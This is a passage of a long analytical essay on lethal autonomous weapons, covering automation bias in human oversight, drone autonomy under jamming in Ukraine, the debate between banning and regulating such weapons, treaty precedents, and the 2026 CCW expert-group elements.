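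A clearer display may not be enough either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people who checked the work of an AI agent that used a computer to answer questions. The researchers designed a screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. A display with the same effect in a military headquarters could make matters worse, because people there would be more confident in judgments that were no more accurate.

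Making the machine more reliable can also weaken the human check. Kahn and colleagues quote a review of earlier experiments in which people made more errors of automation bias with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Hawley saw Patriot crews grow complacent after long periods without a fault. He recommends training on difficult and unusual cases, and keeping people in the job long enough to become experts. The Army has added exercises based on the 2003 shootings and teaches crews how to question the system's classifications. But it has not substantially lengthened the training, and in tests crews still make similar mistakes in situations they have not practised.

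### Attacks too fast for people

In some attacks, even an expert would not have time to examine every target. Suppose a ship's radar detects ten missiles 27 kilometres away, approaching at 900 metres per second. They will arrive in 30 seconds, so an officer who had to approve each defensive shot separately would have three seconds per missile, and less after allowing for the time the interceptors need to reach them.

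After the second Patriot shooting, the US Air Force forbade the batteries to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission, so Hawley thinks the order took Patriot out of combat. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles after the order. Hawley criticises automation more harshly than most engineers do, but he accepts that defence against a large salvo requires it.

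A commander can still make a real decision earlier, about when to switch on the automatic mode, in which direction and for how long. O'Connell's tentative exception for defensive weapons would allow this. But Patriot was a defensive weapon, and the people it killed in 2003 were on its own side. The commander needs to know how many friendly or civilian aircraft are likely to be nearby.

Speed is a weaker excuse in attacks on buildings, which do not move. Nobody has shown that the school in Minab had to be hit within hours, however the database classified it. The shortage of time there came from an American order. Haste can also come from how armies divide work. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, a 2025 paper on drones that accompany a fighter jet, considers a pilot who must fly in combat while choosing from a list of targets that the drones propose. In its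 example, the rushed pilot might not notice that a civilian aircraft has been wrongly tagged as a threat. An air force could avoid that by giving the list to someone who is not flying.

### Jamming in Ukraine

In Ukraine, the main reason for giving drones autonomy is the loss of radio contact. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat experience for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that operators often lose the signal shortly before impact. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* relays the interview. Many drones therefore have the lock-on function that Bumblebee used. The Hornet attack drone, which communicates by satellite, can lose contact even without jamming, because a steep dive can point its antenna away from the sky.

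Zhluktenko says that people remain significantly involved in every system now deployed, especially in choosing the target. Other Ukrainian accounts describe less human involvement. An expert quoted by the Kyiv news agency UNN in *Without GPS and constant communication* says that an operator can guide a drone to the target area, where the drone searches for and identifies the target by itself. The same expert would not trust a drone to fly 200 kilometres alone, because an error on the way could endanger civilians or Ukrainian troops.

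Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia attacked Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use autonomous guidance. She adds that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, but she does not say that the drones over Kyiv did so. Rob Lee, an American analyst of the Russian military, told the BBC that automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026).

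A drone that loses its link can give up the attack, continue to the target its operator chose, or look for a new one. Jamming is a strong argument for letting it continue, because giving up would waste the drone and perhaps the chance to stop an enemy attack. It is a much weaker argument for letting the drone look for a new target, since an army that wants a human to choose can programme it to crash or fly home if it loses the original target. Armies can also avoid jamming by controlling drones through a fibre-optic cable, as both sides do, although the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

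Keeping people involved is still a military disadvantage. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and a pilot who must choose every target can manage only a few drones. If drones that find and attack targets without a pilot become reliable, the side that refuses to use them will need more pilots for the same number of attacks.

### Testing the weapon or protecting the decision

One response to this evidence is to stop relying on the human. If supervisors mostly approve what they see, a law that requires their approval gives false assurance, and regulators should demand better testing of the machine instead. A rough calculation with invented figures supports this for routine conditions. The rate of mistaken attacks is the machine's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that the supervisor misses.

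| Conditions | Machine's error rate | Errors the supervisor catches | Mistaken attacks among those proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, inattentive supervisor | 2% | 5% | 1.9% |
| Familiar, attentive supervisor | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| Unfamiliar, inattentive supervisor | 40% | 5% | 38% |
| Unfamiliar, attentive supervisor | 40% | 50% | 20% |

In familiar conditions, cutting the machine's error rate from 10 to 2 percent would prevent more mistakes than keeping the old machine and hiring attentive supervisors. But the danger is greatest in conditions that the testers did not foresee, where an attentive supervisor prevents 18 more mistaken attacks per 100 proposed than an inattentive one.

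Testing also failed to prevent the errors in both of the best-documented cases, for different reasons. Patriot had made similar errors in operational tests before 2003, but the Army did not act on them. At Minab, no test of Maven's software would have revealed that one entry in a military database was years out of date. Finding that error required comparing the entry with a recent picture. Software could do some of this, and after the strike Palantir built tools that re-examine old intelligence and flag contradictions. A person would still have to take the warning seriously and have the authority to delay the attack.

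The other response is to write rules that give people the time and information for a real decision. Stop Killer Robots told the CCW's expert group in March 2026 that the central issue was the "quality and substance" of human decision-making (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). The evidence favours this approach wherever the attacker can choose the pace, as in most planned strikes on buildings and named individuals. The volunteers who stared at an unmarked image showed that time alone is not enough. The person deciding also needs information that does not come from the machine's own sources. Even the Pentagon's current targeting doctrine, which opens the way to more autonomy, includes a warning against over-reliance on AI.

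People cannot meet a requirement for human approval in missile defence or in the last seconds of a jammed drone's flight. In these cases, it is better to test the weapon, use it only in surroundings like those in the tests, and train the crew to know when to switch it off.

Armies can measure the quality of human approval, so lawmakers do not have to take it on trust. Armies could record how long each officer had to decide, what the officer saw and how many proposals the officer refused. During exercises, they could also add false targets to the list, as airport authorities do when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. If officers approved most of the false targets, the army would have to give them more time, better information or fewer targets before it could claim that a human was deciding.

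## The case for regulating instead of banning

Most opponents of a ban accept that the law should forbid some uses of autonomous weapons. They want the rules to depend on what a weapon attacks, where it operates and how well it performs in tests. They argue that a general ban would not stop the governments most likely to misuse the weapons, and that it might lead to more civilian deaths.

### Who wants what

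The best-known version of this argument comes from two American law professors, Anderson and Waxman. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), they expect autonomy to arrive in small steps and want the rules to develop alongside it. They are wary even of a treaty that only regulates, because new technology could soon make its details useless. They would rather have the United States set standards for its own weapons, explain them in public and persuade its allies to adopt them. They want this work to begin before the weapons are built, since governments find it hard to abandon a design they have already paid for. In *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law* (2017), they again prefer case-by-case legal evaluation to a ban.

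Schmitt's main objection is legal. *A Reply to the Critics* (2013), written against *Losing Humanity*, separates weapons that are unlawful in themselves, such as biological weapons, from lawful weapons that someone uses unlawfully, such as a rifle used to murder a civilian. A weapon is unlawful in itself if nobody can direct it at a military target, if its user cannot control its effects, or if it causes suffering that serves no military purpose. Autonomy alone causes none of these faults, so Schmitt would judge each weapon separately.

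John Lewis argued in a 2015 *Yale Law Journal* essay that existing principles of international law are enough to limit how armies use autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch quotes this argument in *Making the Case* (2016) and replies that the law of war mainly governs use, while a treaty could also stop development and production before the weapons reach governments or armed groups that ignore the law. Crootof (2015) also opposes leaving the matter to existing law, but wants states to regulate the weapons deliberately and soon.

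In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller call for research instead of a ban. The research would identify the combat situations in which machines follow the law better than soldiers do, so that armies can choose which to use.

Some arguments about timing are out of date. Schmitt called a ban premature because no fully autonomous weapon had got past the design stage, although Harpy had been in service for years. Anderson (2017) asked why campaigners were in a hurry over hypothetical weapons when states showed little interest in a treaty on cyber-weapons, which already existed and were spreading. Human Rights Watch wanted a ban before the weapons entered arsenals. Drones that find their own targets have since flown in Ukraine, so the question is no longer premature and a ban can no longer be purely preventive.

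Taken together, these writers' case against a ban has six steps:

1. Autonomy grows by small additions, so a ban has no clear place to begin.
2. The same software serves uses that nobody wants to forbid.
3. Outsiders cannot tell whether a person or a program chose a target.
4. States that keep a ban would therefore lose to those that break it.
5. A ban would also give up weapons that might spare civilians.
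6. States should therefore regulate particular weapons and uses.

### Where a ban would begin

Anderson and Waxman imagine a small armed robot that scouts ahead of soldiers in a town. The first version only identifies enemy weapons for an operator, who decides whether to shoot. A later version shoots unless the operator vetoes the attack. The next one shoots by itself and needs the operator's permission only if its estimate of civilian harm is above a set level. If the enemy can jam the radio link, engineers may remove it. The operator's role shrinks with every change, but there is no obvious point at which the machine takes over.

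Asaro treats this slide as a reason for a ban. If a human must make every decision to kill, engineers know where to stop. In the scout's case, they must stop before the second version, because from that version on the robot attacks if the operator does nothing. Laws often set a fixed limit on something that varies gradually, as speed limits do.

Anderson and Waxman point out that a weapon is effectively autonomous if its operators lack the time or information to make a real decision. Some Patriot crews were in this position in 2003. Whether a weapon falls under the ban would then depend on its crew's training and workload as well as its design, and a treaty that only required a person to press the button would not ensure that the person made a real decision.

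A simple definition of autonomous weapons would cover defensive weapons that few people want to ban. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* calls Phalanx and Iron Dome "automatic" rather than autonomous, but this label explains little, since a Phalanx gun in automatic mode does select and attack targets. The article also lists the features that make these systems tolerable: they are fixed in place or mounted on ships and trailers, they fire at objects, and they repeat preset actions within tight limits. Negotiators could base an exemption on those features. They could settle the status of mines in the same way. Anderson excludes mines because they are passive and do not "target" anyone, while the ICRC includes them.

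Human Rights Watch adds that negotiators usually finish their definitions last. The negotiators of the 1997 mine ban started with a definition from an earlier protocol and were still debating it at the final conference. Anderson and Waxman predicted that agreement on what counts as a prohibited autonomous weapon would be "unattainable". That prediction was half right, because the CCW's members agreed in September 2026 on a description of autonomous weapons in general, but not on which of them to prohibit.

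### Shared software and hidden programs

The software that lets a drone track a lorry its pilot has chosen can also help it pick out a lorry by itself. Making the drone autonomous may require little more than removing the step in which the pilot confirms the target. Anderson and Waxman expect industry to develop much of this technology for civilian purposes, which makes a ban on development hard to apply.

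Human Rights Watch replies that its ban would cover research only if the technology could be used only for fully autonomous weapons, or if developers explicitly intended it for them. Work on self-driving cars and remotely piloted drones could continue. This addresses the concern that a ban would cover too much, but it leaves the ban on development weak, because very little recognition software has only one use and a developer who wants to evade the ban will not state that intent.

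A ban can work even when the banned technology also has civilian uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbids any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, including chlorine, which waterworks need every day. But the treaty also has inspectors who visit factories and measure stocks. They could not do the same with software, because anyone can copy it in seconds.

Inspecting the weapons themselves would be no easier, because a crew can change a drone's program, which is also a problem for O'Connell's rule. Human Rights Watch argues that a ban would still be easier to enforce than regulation, because monitors would not have to judge whether each use met a set of conditions. That is true only after investigators have established that a weapon acted alone. The drone that struck the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia had no communication antenna, which was good evidence that it had. If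 it had carried an antenna, investigators would have needed the drone's records to learn whether anybody had used the antenna.

Regulation has the same problem, as Anderson and Waxman admit. They ask whether outsiders can discuss a weapon's compliance with the law when the relevant differences are hidden deep in its code. They propose that the United States publish its review procedures and share test results with allies. Rivals would have little reason to find this reassuring, though allies might.

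### Rivals and the claim of inevitability

Anderson and Waxman expect a ban to have the least influence on the states most likely to build the weapons, and they fear that states which joined would break it. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates why. Each number is the benefit to one of two rival states, and both face the same choice.

| | Rival keeps the ban | Rival breaks the ban |
|---|---|---|
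| Keep the ban | 3 | 1 |
| Break the ban | 4 | 2 |

A state gains one point by breaking the ban, whatever its rival does. But if both break it, each gets 2 points instead of the 3 they would get by both complying. Human Rights Watch uses the same reasoning to support a treaty, arguing that an arms race would give the leading states only a brief advantage and leave every state worse off.

The model supports Human Rights Watch if a treaty can make cheating expensive enough. A state will keep the ban if

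chance of being caught × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

If a state would gain 1 unit from breaking a ban and has a 10 percent chance of being caught, the loss from being caught must exceed 10 units to deter it, or 2 units if the chance is 50 percent. Rules that left most militarily useful weapons lawful would reduce the gain from breaking them. If the gain fell to 0.2 units, a loss above 2 would be enough even at a 10 percent chance of being caught. This is a good argument for narrow prohibitions.

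Narrower rules would not end cheating. Anderson and Waxman themselves warn that an unlawful autonomous weapon is much easier to build than a lawful one. They imagine a state selling a robot for urban combat that shoots at anyone who is firing but cannot take account of bystanders. An army that followed the rules would have to face this weapon and could not use one like it.

They also call growing autonomy inevitable, because combat is getting faster and the same advances are under way in cars, financial trading and medicine. They deny that this prediction is a disguised threat, and they believe people can still decide how to regulate the weapons. But the spread of automation does not make every use of it inevitable, since a country can have self-driving cars and still forbid drones to choose whom to kill. In 2013 Schmitt himself quoted a document in which the Pentagon said it had no plans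 for lethal autonomous weapons beyond supervised ones for local defence.

O'Connell objects to the thinking behind the arms race. She argues that governments will reinterpret any rule that slows them down if they think security depends on having the latest weapons. She believes that security depends first on respect for legal principles that nobody may bend to get those weapons. This gives a state a reason to keep a ban, but does little to protect a state whose neighbour has ignored one. Article 36 replies more practically that most governments that had spoken on the subject by 2016 said they did not intend to develop autonomous weapons. It adds that diplomats who treat these weapons as inevitable have given up part of the negotiation before it starts.

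### Lives that a ban might cost

Schmitt calls it arguably irresponsible to ban autonomous weapons before anyone understands what they can do, because commanders might lose a means of sparing civilians. In The New Republic's *Armed Robots*, Anderson and Waxman call a ban on research "especially pernicious" and argue that it would keep future generations from learning what protection they had lost. They also reject withholding safer weapons to make leaders hesitate to go to war, which they say treats soldiers and civilians as hostages.

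Human Rights Watch answers that most of the benefits do not require a machine to make the decision to kill. A remotely piloted drone can use the same sensors for precision and keep its operator out of danger. Asaro would spend the research money on helping people make better decisions. Human Rights Watch also appeals to the precautionary principle, best known from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. It holds that governments need not wait for scientific certainty before acting against serious or irreversible harm. The principle does not settle the matter, because a ban might also lead to deaths, which are irreversible too.

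Trabucco and Heller propose replacing these guesses with evidence. For each rule of the law of war, researchers would list the mental tasks a fighter must complete to follow it. They would measure how well soldiers and machines perform those tasks now, estimate how far each could improve, and then map the situations in which one does better than the other.

Trabucco and Heller give an example from Afghanistan, where American soldiers saw a group of women and girls cutting grass in an area where fighters had attacked Americans before. The women and girls had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass. The soldiers mistook them for men and their sickles for guns, killed one and wounded four. To avoid this, an attacker had to recognise civilian clothes, notice that nobody wore a fighter's badge, see that the group was cutting grass rather than digging positions, and tell a sickle from a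 rifle. Trabucco and Heller also cite an experiment in which people holding a gun were more likely to think that others were holding guns too, a bias that a machine would not have.

The proposal is sensible, but Trabucco and Heller call efforts to ban autonomous weapons unethical before anyone has done the research, on the grounds that machines might one day outperform soldiers. In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Heller acknowledges that Elke Schwarz, Neil Renic and Marta Bo all consider him too optimistic about technology. Even good results would not settle whether the machine should make the decision. Software that recognised the sickles could have warned the soldiers, who would then have decided whether to shoot. To justify letting the machine decide, researchers would have to show that it did better than a soldier who had its advice.

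Letting a machine decide has the clearest advantage when a person cannot react in time or stay in contact with the weapon. Missile defence is the main example, and the leading proposals for a ban now allow it. Many of the other cases are attacks on military objects beyond radio range, often at sea or in sparsely populated areas. Anderson and Waxman expect the first lawful autonomous weapons to operate in such places because few civilians are there, but this also means the weapons would save few civilian lives. They could save many more in towns, where they are also hardest to use lawfully.

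### What the rules would contain

Regulation could set different rules for defending against missiles and for attacking people. A ship's gun, for example, could be allowed to fire automatically at incoming objects if its crew supervised it and watched for other aircraft. Regulation can also include some bans. In a 2009 article that Human Rights Watch quotes, Armin Krishnan proposed allowing defensive uses, restricting offensive ones considerably, and banning a few types, including robots that evolve or copy themselves.

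Trabucco and Heller adopt Sassòli's suggestion that weapons which might kill people but cannot make difficult distinctions should select targets only from categories that are "without question, targetable". Tanks would normally qualify, and soldiers might later, because Trabucco and Heller expect software to recognise surrender eventually. Anderson and Waxman suggest a simpler safeguard for early weapons, which would have to hold fire or refer the decision to an operator whenever they detected a human within a set distance of the target. A weapon that targets people could not work under that rule without an operator, so the rule would have much the same effect as Article 36's ban on targeting people.

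Limits on where and when an autonomous weapon may be used could depend on the type of operation. Anderson and Waxman mention a protocol that would set how much automation is acceptable in, for example, naval combat between machines. A commander might have permission to use a submarine-hunting weapon for a day in a closed area of sea, but not near a port.

Testing standards could set numerical limits on failure, as the 1996 protocol on mines does for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. At least 90 percent of these mines must destroy themselves within 30 days, and a back-up must ensure that no more than 1 in 1,000 still works after 120 days. To be 95 percent confident of meeting the 1-in-1,000 limit, an army would have to test about 3,000 mines without finding one that still worked. A similar rule for autonomous weapons could limit how often they select a wrong target.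 It would also have to specify the surroundings, because a weapon that passes in a desert may fail in a suburb.

Governments could develop other standards together. Anderson and Waxman point to the *Tallinn Manual*, in which legal experts set out how existing law applies to cyber warfare. They also suggest that American standards could form the basis for export controls.

Human Rights Watch fears that armies will ignore such limits once they own the weapons. Defenders of cluster munitions used to say that armies could lawfully drop them on a military target in an empty desert. The United States and Britain used them in populated areas of Iraq in 2003, and Israel did so in Lebanon in 2006. This is strong evidence against relying on a commander's promise to use a weapon only in safe places, but weaker evidence against technical limits, such as software that will not work outside a set area.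 Human Rights Watch warns, however, that users could override these too.

### Whether national reviews are enough

Many opponents of a ban rely on weapons reviews to stop unlawful designs. The group Article 36 objects that few states are known to conduct these reviews, and it also criticizes how they are done. Only some reviewers consider human rights law. Most known teams consist largely of lawyers, who may not understand a complex computer system. No outside body checks their work, and other governments have no formal way to object. Two states could therefore review the same drone and reach opposite conclusions, and the public might never hear about either review.

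Schmitt's account of reviews supports part of this criticism. Reviewers consider a weapon's normal, expected use. They generally do not decide whether an attack would be proportionate, because that depends on the circumstances. Schmitt therefore doubts that reviews will prevent the development of autonomous weapons as a class, which doesn't trouble him because he considers many of them lawful. But since reviews generally leave out proportionality, a government cannot cite its review as proof that it will use a weapon lawfully.

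The two sides also disagree about whether reviews have ever blocked a weapon. Article 36 found no evidence that they had kept a problematic weapon out of service. Anderson and Waxman, relying on their own interviews, write that Pentagon lawyers rejected blinding lasers in the 1990s and, reportedly, some cyber-weapons later. The laser example is weaker evidence than it seems, because a US Army legal review in 1988 had found that soldiers could lawfully use lasers against people's eyes, and the Pentagon changed its policy in 1995, while states were negotiating a ban.

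The advocacy group Article 36 wants better weapons reviews as well as a treaty. It worked with Harvard's human rights clinic to study how Britain and the European Union regulate medicines, pesticides, nuclear power and police weapons. Weapons reviews based on those systems could include several stages of assessment, a new review whenever evidence of harm appears, and an independent body to enforce the results. At the CCW in 2016, the United States proposed a non-binding document describing a thorough review process. Such a document could help careful governments, but reviewers in different countries would still need an international rule on human control to apply the same standard.

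### Blinding lasers

In October 1995 CCW members adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently. More than 100 states have accepted it, including China, Russia and, since 2009, the United States. Iran and North Korea are among the states that have not. A Chinese company had offered a portable blinding laser for sale in 1995, and American researchers had built prototypes, but no army is known to have used such weapons on a large scale since.

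The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons is the best precedent for banning a weapon before it spreads. It is narrower than campaigners sometimes imply, because it forbids using and transferring the weapons but not developing or producing them. It also permits lasers that blind someone as a side effect of disabling a camera or a gunsight.

Schmitt considers the prohibition of blinding lasers the only modern ban on a weapon that armies had not yet fielded. He thinks armies gave up little by accepting it, because they could keep dazzling lasers. Like blinding lasers, autonomous weapons provoke moral disgust regardless of how many casualties they cause. But an army short of soldiers or facing heavy jamming has no equally good substitute for them. A ban limited to weapons that target people would be closer to the laser ban, since armies would keep the autonomous weapons that attack missiles, radars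 and tanks.

### Mines

Two international agreements on anti-personnel mines are in force. A 1996 protocol regulates the mines, and its members include the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan. A 1997 treaty bans them completely, and more than 160 states joined it, but those five did not.

Trabucco and Heller overstate the resistance to the ban on anti-personnel mines. They call the ban a pyrrhic victory because, they write, nearly every state that has made, traded or used the mines either refused to ratify it or rejected a categorical ban. But Italy, once one of the largest exporters, joined, as did Britain, France and Germany. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. *Landmine Monitor*, the campaign's annual survey, recorded more than 9,000 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 1999, and about 3,500 in 2013. The ban also influenced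 the United States, which hardly used anti-personnel mines after 1991 but agreed in November 2024 to send some to Ukraine.

The recent record is worse. The recorded toll rose above 6,000 in 2024. Withdrawals from the mine ban treaty took effect for Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in December 2025, for Finland in January 2026 and for Poland in February. All five countries border Russia, which never joined the ban. Under the treaty, a withdrawal does not take effect while the state is at war, so Ukraine instead announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the text does not provide for suspension.

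The withdrawals support Anderson and Waxman's warning that states under threat will not give up a useful weapon while their rivals keep it. But the five governments left openly and waited the required six months, so the ban still affected their behaviour. They also remain members of the 1996 protocol, so when the ban lapsed for them, they still had to record their minefields and either fence their mines or limit how long they stay active.

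Regulation has failed too. The 1996 protocol, which Russia accepted in 2005, protected civilians in Ukraine no better than the ban that Russia refused to join. Ukrainian deminers have still found Russian mines and booby traps in homes and fields.

### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters smaller bombs. Many of these don't explode when they land, and kill people later. States that wanted a ban negotiated a treaty outside the CCW in 2007 and 2008, and about 110 states belong to it. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Ukraine stayed out. By the end of 2023, members had destroyed all their declared stocks, nearly 1.5 million munitions. But Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in July 2023. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first state to leave the treaty.

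The Convention on Cluster Munitions offers the most useful lesson in how to draw lines, because it bans a class of weapons but uses measurable features to exempt some that select their own targets. Its definition leaves out munitions with fewer than ten submunitions if each weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and attack a single target, and can both destroy and deactivate itself electronically. Germany could therefore join and keep its SMArt 155 shells, which carry two submunitions that search for vehicles.

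| Precedent | What autonomous weapons have in common with it | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Moral objections apart from the number of casualties | Armies have no equally good substitute |
| Anti-personnel mines | A sensor triggers the attack, and the user may not know who will die | Most do not stay dangerous for years, and a software change can alter what they do |
| Cluster munitions | Safer in empty country, but tempting to use near towns | No comparable record of civilian casualties yet |

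When a ban has no regulating treaty beside it, states outside the ban can be left with no treaty limits specific to the weapon, as cluster munitions also show. In 2011 the CCW considered a protocol that would have prohibited cluster munitions made before 1980 and restricted newer ones. The United States, Russia and China were willing to negotiate on those terms. About 50 states, most of them members of the ban, rejected the text because they thought it would legitimize the weapons it still allowed. This protected the ban's stricter standard, but the largest owners accepted no new limits. When Lithuania left the ban, no weaker treaty on cluster munitions still bound it, whereas one on mines did when it later left the mine ban.

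## The competing rules compared, and what states agreed in 2026

A strict treaty on cluster munitions binds some states, and the rest face no specific limits on these weapons. Autonomous weapons could lead to the same split, because the United States and Russia oppose binding rules that about 100 other governments want. Four texts show what those rules might be: the treaty that campaigners want, a shorter proposal from the ICRC, the US directive, and the elements that the CCW's expert group adopted in September 2026.

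### The campaigners' treaty

In a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2026), that organisation, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots asked CCW members in November for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol. It would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. The campaign's fullest outline of such a treaty is still the *Key Elements* of 2019, which contains:

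- a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force;
- bans on weapons that select and attack targets without that control, and on weapons that target people by sensor data such as weight, heat or sound;
- duties on anyone who uses other weapons that choose targets by sensor.

To meet those duties, users would have to understand what might set a weapon off, have time to deliberate, and limit its targets, area and duration. The weapon would have to be predictable and reliable, and a person would need to be able to intervene after activating it. The outline mentions verification but gives no method for inspecting software.

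Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) accepted the expert group's draft as a basis for negotiations but criticized it for not banning weapons that target people. It also criticized the draft for treating human control mainly as a way to obey existing law, which the campaign fears will push aside broader reasons for control, such as dignity.

### The ICRC's two clauses

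In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC set out its main demands in two clauses for the expert group to add to its draft. One would forbid states to develop or use autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The other would restrict all remaining autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. The ICRC also wanted to keep the draft's existing clause prohibiting the use of a weapon whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires.

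The words "presence, proximity or contact" come from the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 ban. Read literally, the clause would ban those mines again for any state that accepted it. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states, which recently left the mine ban, would probably argue that a mine does not "select" anyone.

The ICRC's ban covers weapons "designed or used" to attack people, so an army could not escape it by calling a sensor a vehicle detector and then using it to attack motorcyclists. The restriction to objects that are military objectives by nature makes evasion even harder, because it rules out motorcycles as targets.

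This restriction has a military disadvantage. An army could not send an autonomous weapon after civilian lorries carrying ammunition, even on a road that only enemy troops use. It would need a piloted drone or another weapon whose operator chooses the lorry. But a lorry's status can change within hours, and a recent human check is most useful for targets like that.

### The American directive

Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it bans no type of weapon. In its 2018 paper for the expert group, the United States said that no fixed level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. On this view, the aim is for machines to carry out the intentions of the people who use them. For a missile-defence gun, the appropriate judgment may be the decision to switch on the automatic mode.

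The procedure behind this flexible phrase is fairly demanding. Testers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces field them. But the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review if the military need is urgent, and commanders are most likely to ask for a waiver in wartime.

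The directive binds only the Pentagon, and an administration can rewrite it without the consent of Congress or other countries. In June 2026 the president ordered the Pentagon to revise it within 90 days, a deadline that passed by late September. The requirements described here are from the 2023 version, and a revision could loosen or tighten any of them. The April 2026 targeting doctrine already makes more autonomy possible.

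### The expert group's elements

In 2023, CCW members asked the expert group to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties, 2025), without deciding in advance whether the instrument would be binding. The group adopted its elements on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

The draft from the previous December is the *Rolling text* (2025) of the group, which the UN abbreviates as GGE on LAWS. Its firmest clauses would prohibit using autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, using them when nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as that law requires, and using them to attack civilians. All three are already illegal with any weapon. The draft's practical measures could have added more, but most were worded only as things states "should" do.

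Under those measures, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. They should also make sure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention, including by learning during use. This would address O'Connell's worry about software that drifts from its instructions. Under another measure, people should be able to deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" the weapon should destroy or deactivate itself. A simple timer would satisfy that wording, although the ICRC does not consider a timer enough by itself.

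The text changed repeatedly before its adoption. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained the late changes in the session on 3 September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He described the adopted version to CCW members the following week, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

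| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | What happened by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot obey the law of war | States "shall refrain", except for training and countermeasures | The chair deleted the clause on 3 September |
| Permitted targets | Restrict use to "military objects" | Absent from the July draft |
| The human role | "human judgement and control", suited to the context | The chair described it as "control and human judgment" |
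| Purpose of that role | Compliance with international law, in particular the law of war | Compliance with international law "applicable in armed conflict" |
| Knowledge of the weapon | Ensure that commanders and operators understand it | Ensure that it "can be understood" |

Deleting the clause on manufacture and transfer was the greatest loss for anyone who wants to stop unlawful weapons before they reach a battlefield. The chair explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and that "should" would have weakened duties states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Armenia also wanted the text to cover the risk that buyers pass weapons on to others.

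The restriction to "military objects" would have mattered more in combat. A state that followed the measure literally would not have used autonomous weapons against soldiers, since they are not objects. Though only a recommendation, the measure was the closest the group came to the ban on targeting people that the ICRC and the campaigners want.

Changing the order of "human judgement and control" makes it less clear that the control must be human. The reference to law "applicable in armed conflict" also gives less guidance to a police force that wants the same drones.

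The group also strengthened its text for a time. The December draft required neither predictability nor reliability, but by July, according to the ICRC, the draft required both and also called for people to be able to trace and explain how a weapon works. Some delegations objected that these were not agreed terms in the law of war, so the chair added explanations. When presenting the adopted report, the chair mentioned only the requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's use and effects.

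IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), from an Indian news agency, relays a Washington Post report that the United States and Russia forced the removal of several safeguards, including a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. Under the nearest clause in the December draft, states were to ensure that a human assesses the legal obligations, particularly where a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Human review of each target would have come close to the rule that O'Connell and Article 36 want, and would have been hard to apply to missile defence.

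Austria complained the following week that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. It still considered the agreed text a solid basis for negotiations, as did Human Rights Watch.

### What "control" means to those who agreed to it

Before the adoption, Türkiye put its interpretation on the record, according to a United Nations transcript. It understood the references to control and human judgment as creating no legal standard beyond the existing law of war, and as not requiring constant, direct human control over a weapon at every phase of its use. It also read each "must" as a reminder of duties that a state already has. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, so on this reading the paragraph on weapons reviews does not bind it to the Protocol's duty to conduct them.

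Türkiye accepted that a weapon must not change its mission by itself, but read this as allowing autonomous functions within limits that a person has already authorised. A drone sent to attack any soldier in a certain area could meet that condition, because a person authorised the category of target and the area in advance. Schmitt and Thurnher would count this as a human decision, but O'Connell and Moyes would not.

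Russia told the September meeting that human control is important for complying with the law, but that each state should choose its own forms and methods. Austria said that humans must always remain in control and warned against allowing many different national interpretations. Both states had joined the same consensus.

Crootof's worry that states could endorse "meaningful human control" and change nothing also applies to the elements. Türkiye's reading is legally hard to fault, because the group had no mandate to write a treaty, as France and Portugal reminded delegates. But the elements also contain more specific measures, for example on changes a weapon makes to its own mission. A government that builds a weapon able to change its target profile in flight would have to explain why it ignored a measure it had agreed to.

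### The five weapons under each text

The table applies O'Connell's rule and the four texts to the weapons described at the start. "Permitted" means a text adds no conditions specific to autonomous weapons, and "restricted" means it allows the weapon under such conditions. The general law of war applies in every case.

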